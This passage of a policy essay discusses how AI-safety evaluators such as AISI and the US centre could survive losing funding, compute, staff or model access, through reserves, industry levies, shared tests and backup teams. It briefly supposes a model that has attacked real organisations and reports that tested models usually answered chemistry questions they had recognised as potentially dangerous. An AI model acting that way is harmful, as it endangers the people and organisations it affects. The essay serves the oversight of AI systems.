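Developers could also promise to keep a tested version available for, say, 90 days after announcing its retirement, so that evaluators can finish and repeat their tests. The promise would need an exception for emergencies, because a contract should not force anyone to continue a dangerous test when a model has just attacked real organisations. The contract could still require the developer to explain any pause in access and set a date for reviewing it.

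Donors often dislike funding reserves because the money sits unused most of the time. The $5.8m in the example would pay about 17 people for a year. Evaluators could set aside less if they shared a reserve. Suppose ten evaluators each need $5.8m, and each has a 10% chance of losing its main funder in any year. If the losses are unrelated, then in about 99 years out of 100 no more than three evaluators will lose their main funder. A shared fund of $17.5m would therefore nearly always be enough, compared with $58m if each evaluator saved separately. But if all ten depend on Good Ventures, they will probably lose their funding together, and the shared fund will need the full $58m.

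The US centre might be able to draw on other government money. IFP says the Commerce Department could use its Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, to cover a funding gap until Congress provides more. NIST's leaders also have considerable discretion over about 70% of its $1.1bn research account. Either source could replace the centre's expiring loan, but would not protect the centre from the administration, which controls both sources and ordered the centre to stop publishing.

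### Multi-year and assessed contributions

Funders can also commit money for several years at a time. If three equal funders make three-year grants that end in different years, an evaluator should never lose more than a third of its money in one year. However, the funders can't move the money if a better project appears. AISI's planned budget already runs to 2029/30, but a future government could change it. A multi-year appropriation for the US centre would have avoided the fall from about $15m to $10m that it faces when its loan ends.

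An assessed contribution is a membership fee set by a formula, like the dues that countries pay to WHO. Governments could fund a joint evaluation budget this way, but a formula based only on the size of government budgets would make the other members dependent on the United States again. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on its centre as Britain does on AISI, it would spend $850m a year, roughly ten times AISI's budget.

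A cap on the largest share solves most of this problem. If the largest member leaves after paying a share *s* of the budget, the others must raise their payments by *s*/(1 − *s*) to fill the gap. With a cap of 22%, which the UN uses for its regular budget, they would have to pay up to 28% more. If the largest member had paid 80%, they would have to pay five times as much. WHO's members agreed to raise their dues by 20% after the United States announced its exit, so 28% seems achievable.

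Countries can fail to pay their dues, as the United States did when it left WHO. The other members could reasonably respond by withholding members-only benefits, such as votes on which tests to run and places for visiting researchers. Withholding a warning about a dangerous model would be a mistake, because an attack on a country that hadn't paid could easily spread to those that had.

### A levy on developers

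After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German safety inspection organisations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which leading AI companies would pay 0.05% of their AI capital spending into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay evaluators.

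At that rate, a company that invests $19bn would pay $9.5m, and one that invests $100bn would pay $50m. Covering the $84m annual cost of the fully equipped US centre would take $168bn of investment. The fund would also grow with the industry, which would help with the rising cost of testing the newest models.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy, because developers rent much of their computing power and the capital spending on it appears in cloud companies' accounts. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a better measure, which it uses only to decide which companies to regulate. The measure covers what a company spends on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however its accountants classify the spending. The bill's top category starts at $10bn over three years. If five companies each spent that minimum, a 0.05% levy would raise only about $8m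 a year in total, and a 0.5% levy would raise $83m.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A voluntary fund would be quick to set up, but a company that disliked the results could stop paying, so a levy needs to be required by law. Even a compulsory levy would depend on a few companies. If four of them paid $50m, $30m, $20m and $10m, the largest would provide 45% of the money, and a slump in AI investment would cut all four payments.

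A levy would soften the loss of funding from a government or a large foundation, and it would remove a developer's power to dismiss an evaluator that it pays directly. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing Enron's accounts and earning millions from the company in consulting fees.

Companies that pay collectively may still capture the body they fund. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes funding an American AI regulator through fees from the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does. But the FDA negotiates its performance goals for drug reviews with the industry every five years, when Congress renews the fees. AI companies could use similar negotiations to demand faster and shallower tests. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, has also warned of capture and of "regulatory moats",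 according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A regulatory moat is a rule that established companies can afford to follow but new competitors can't. A percentage levy creates a smaller moat than a fixed fee.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* offers a partial solution in which industry pays for shared testing equipment and neutral sources pay for deciding what counts as safe. This would protect the most sensitive decisions, but whoever pays for the equipment can still influence which tests are easy to run. The law should therefore fix the rate companies pay and give them no say in how the fund spends the money.

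### A foundation beside the standards institute

The US Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (EPIC Act) would create a nonprofit foundation outside the government to support NIST. The foundation could give NIST money and property, pay for research on benchmarks, and provide visiting researchers with stipends, health insurance or housing. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25m a year to the foundation, enough for one to four technical posts. The foundation would have to plan to support itself within five years.

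The commerce secretary would appoint the first eleven voting directors, after asking the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a list of candidates. The board would fill later vacancies itself, and Commerce Department employees couldn't be voting members. The foundation would therefore become more independent over time, although the first directors could serve for about five years.

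When NIST lost staff in 2025, such a foundation could have paid some of them as visiting researchers, if NIST had agreed to host them. The foundation could also have hired outsiders to test Chinese open-weight models after the centre's reports stopped. It couldn't have made the centre publish, because the bill gives it no control over federal employees. IFP supports the bill but says the centre would still need appropriations for its core work.

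The main worry is still that developers could be donors. The bill requires limits on donors' power to decide how the foundation uses their gifts, and a yearly report naming every donor and any conditions. Those are decent safeguards against a donor buying a particular result, but the centre could still become reluctant to upset a company that pays for half its fellowships. The foundation should therefore also cap the share of donations that comes from each developer.

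Congress has shown little urgency. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 8673, the EPIC Act* (2024), the full committee approved an earlier version of the bill in June 2024. AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the current version after its introduction in the Senate on 1 April 2025. The current version will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

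### Public computing power

Small evaluators could use public supercomputers if a cloud company stopped giving them computing credits. Scientists could use the machines in normal times, and evaluators could have the right to interrupt them in an emergency, so governments wouldn't need to leave any idle. If a £750m supercomputer lasts five years, 5% of its time is worth about £7.5m a year, ignoring electricity and staff.

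Government-owned computers don't help evaluators with closed models, and a government can withdraw its computers as easily as a company can. Two governments could give each other's evaluators emergency time on their machines, which would at least protect against a sudden withdrawal by one of them.

### Open tools and shared tests

AISI released Inspect, its testing software, in April 2024. Evaluators use it to combine a set of questions, a method for getting the model to answer them and a way of scoring the answers. They can then run the same test on another model with little extra work. Inspect also supports tool use, long conversations and scoring by a second AI model. The licence lets anyone copy and change the software, so AISI can't take back copies others already have.

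A replacement team could therefore start with working software. Two engineers to maintain it, at $350,000 each, would cost $700,000 a year.

Sharing the tests themselves is harder. AISI published dozens in November 2024. But developers may train later models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the models' scores misleading. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the software and keeping the questions private. NIST began a programme of this kind in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Outside experts submit questions, NIST runs leading models on them in a closed environment, and the developers don't see the data. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

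The US centre also has a new private chemistry test, DualChem, which it developed with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so the centre should make sure it can run and update DualChem without Scale.

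A private test can be lost if its owner stops work. To prevent this, the owner could leave an encrypted copy with an institution in another country and give the key to a third party, who would release it if the owner stopped work. This would cost very little, but it would not suit some tests of biological or nuclear knowledge, because the questions themselves may reveal secrets.

### A second team for each critical test

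A test is only useful if someone can run it and understand the results. A second team could keep a working copy of each of the most important tests, practise running it once a year and hold the necessary security clearances. Two people for each test would cost $700,000 a year, so ten tests would cost $7m. That is nearly half the US centre's 2026 budget but only about 8% of AISI's planned spending for 2025/26.

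The second team would be useful even if the first never left, because it could repeat surprising results and look for mistakes like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, though critics can fairly say that the money would be better spent on testing more models. The second team should design part of the test itself, because two teams that run identical tests will miss the same problems. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

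The second team also needs a different funder and, ideally, a different government. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to let both the US centre and Britain's AISI test its models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. If the US centre can't publish its results, AISI may still be able to. If the US government bars foreigners from testing American models, the best substitute is an American nonprofit such as METR. A very important test therefore needs two backups, one abroad and one at a non-government organisation in the United States. Neither could test Microsoft's models if the company refused access.

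Regulators can also cause a withdrawal. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would have to revoke the licence of an evaluator whose methods had become obsolete. The rule is sensible, but it could leave several companies without an evaluator on the same day if no other evaluator was ready to take over.

### The International Network

The obvious place for governments to organise some of this is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they founded in November 2024 with the United States as its first chair. The official list has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* gives the number as eleven.

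The members have published the results of three joint exercises. In the first, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to learn why different institutes got different results from the same test. In the second, they tested models' safeguards in ten languages. In the third, whose results AISI published in July 2025, they tested AI agents on fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

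These exercises were mainly about improving methods. The American and British institutes ran their 2024 joint tests of unreleased models under their own agreement.

In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the group's evolving priorities. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. Britain also took over as coordinator, although the American centre hosted the San Diego meeting where members confirmed the change. In February 2026 CAISI said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

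The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide explains how to choose a test, get the best performance from a model, keep results comparable and record what happened. If a supplier withdraws, a replacement team that follows the same guide is more likely to produce results that others can compare with the old ones. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to decide first which results would change someone's decision, then run cheap tests and investigate further only where those tests find something.

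The Network could do more by dividing the work. If ten institutes each built the same ten tests, they would build 100 in total, counting duplicates, but with one lead institute and one deputy for each test they would build only 20, or two each. Members would have to accept that a foreign institute ran some tests they cared about, and the deputies would need regular practice.

Secrecy limits this plan. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests could expose sensitive information, and that a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software. They think testing protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI are better suited to cooperation. They were writing about rivals such as the United States and China, but the Network's members face a milder version of the problem. Canada's institute recommends publishing an evaluation's purpose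 and methods while withholding dangerous data and jailbreak details. Only close allies are likely to share that data, so Britain is the natural deputy for a secret American test, but it depends on American companies for the models.

### The Network without its largest members

If the United States left the Network, the other members would lose the centre's expertise and its links to American security agencies. They wouldn't automatically lose access to American models, because developers give access to each institute separately. But the Network couldn't restore that access if Washington blocked it.

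Britain's departure would do more immediate damage to the Network's ordinary work, because AISI is much better funded than the US centre, coordinates the group and maintains Inspect. Singapore, which has helped lead joint tests, could probably take over the coordination, but replacing AISI's staff and budget would take much longer.

The other eight members could still test open-weight models together, including in languages that American and British testers know poorly. They could keep using Inspect and update the guide. They would also include the EU, the only member that can legally compel access, though confidentiality rules would limit what it could share with the other seven. They probably couldn't build another Zero Energy soon, and they would have little access to closed models before release. So the Network could survive as a way of sharing methods, but its members would know much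 less about the newest models.

Before the Network existed, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger body in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. This consortium of evaluators and developers would decide which tests mattered most, assign them to evaluators and accredit those evaluators. The paper listed only six outside evaluators, among them Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center.

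With six evaluators and five developers, a central body would have replaced 30 separate relationships with 11. But it would have been a single point of failure, and the developers would have been members of the organisation that assigned their tests. The Network avoids the second problem because its members are governments, but it doesn't accredit outside evaluators or assign tests to them.

Belfield (2024) went further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He suggested that the Network could grow into an international agency that checks how countries regulate AI, and that only countries meeting its standards should be able to import the most advanced chips. The import rule would give governments a strong reason to stay, but it would also give great power to the countries that control the chips, above all the United States, which could still leave or block supplies.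 Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build.

### Which inputs can be insured

| Input | Best protection | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Reserves, staggered grants, capped dues or a levy | Several funders leaving at once |
| **Computing power** | Public machines in more than one country | The use of closed models |
| **Staff** | A second team that practises the test | Very rare skills and clearances that only one government can grant |
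| **Authority to publish** | A law requiring publication, and an evaluator outside that government | Classified findings, and a legislature that repeals the law |
| **Access to an open-weight model** | A private copy | The developer's next model |
| **Access to a closed model** | A legal duty with a notice period | A ban by the developer's home government |

Insurance works best for money and computing power, because one dollar or computer can usually replace another. It works less well for staff, who need time to learn a difficult test. Authority needs the most care, because being allowed to publish a warning doesn't make anyone act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast.

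The $5.8m reserve and a year of backup teams for ten tests would together cost about $13m, but money could not buy similar protection for access to an unreleased closed model.
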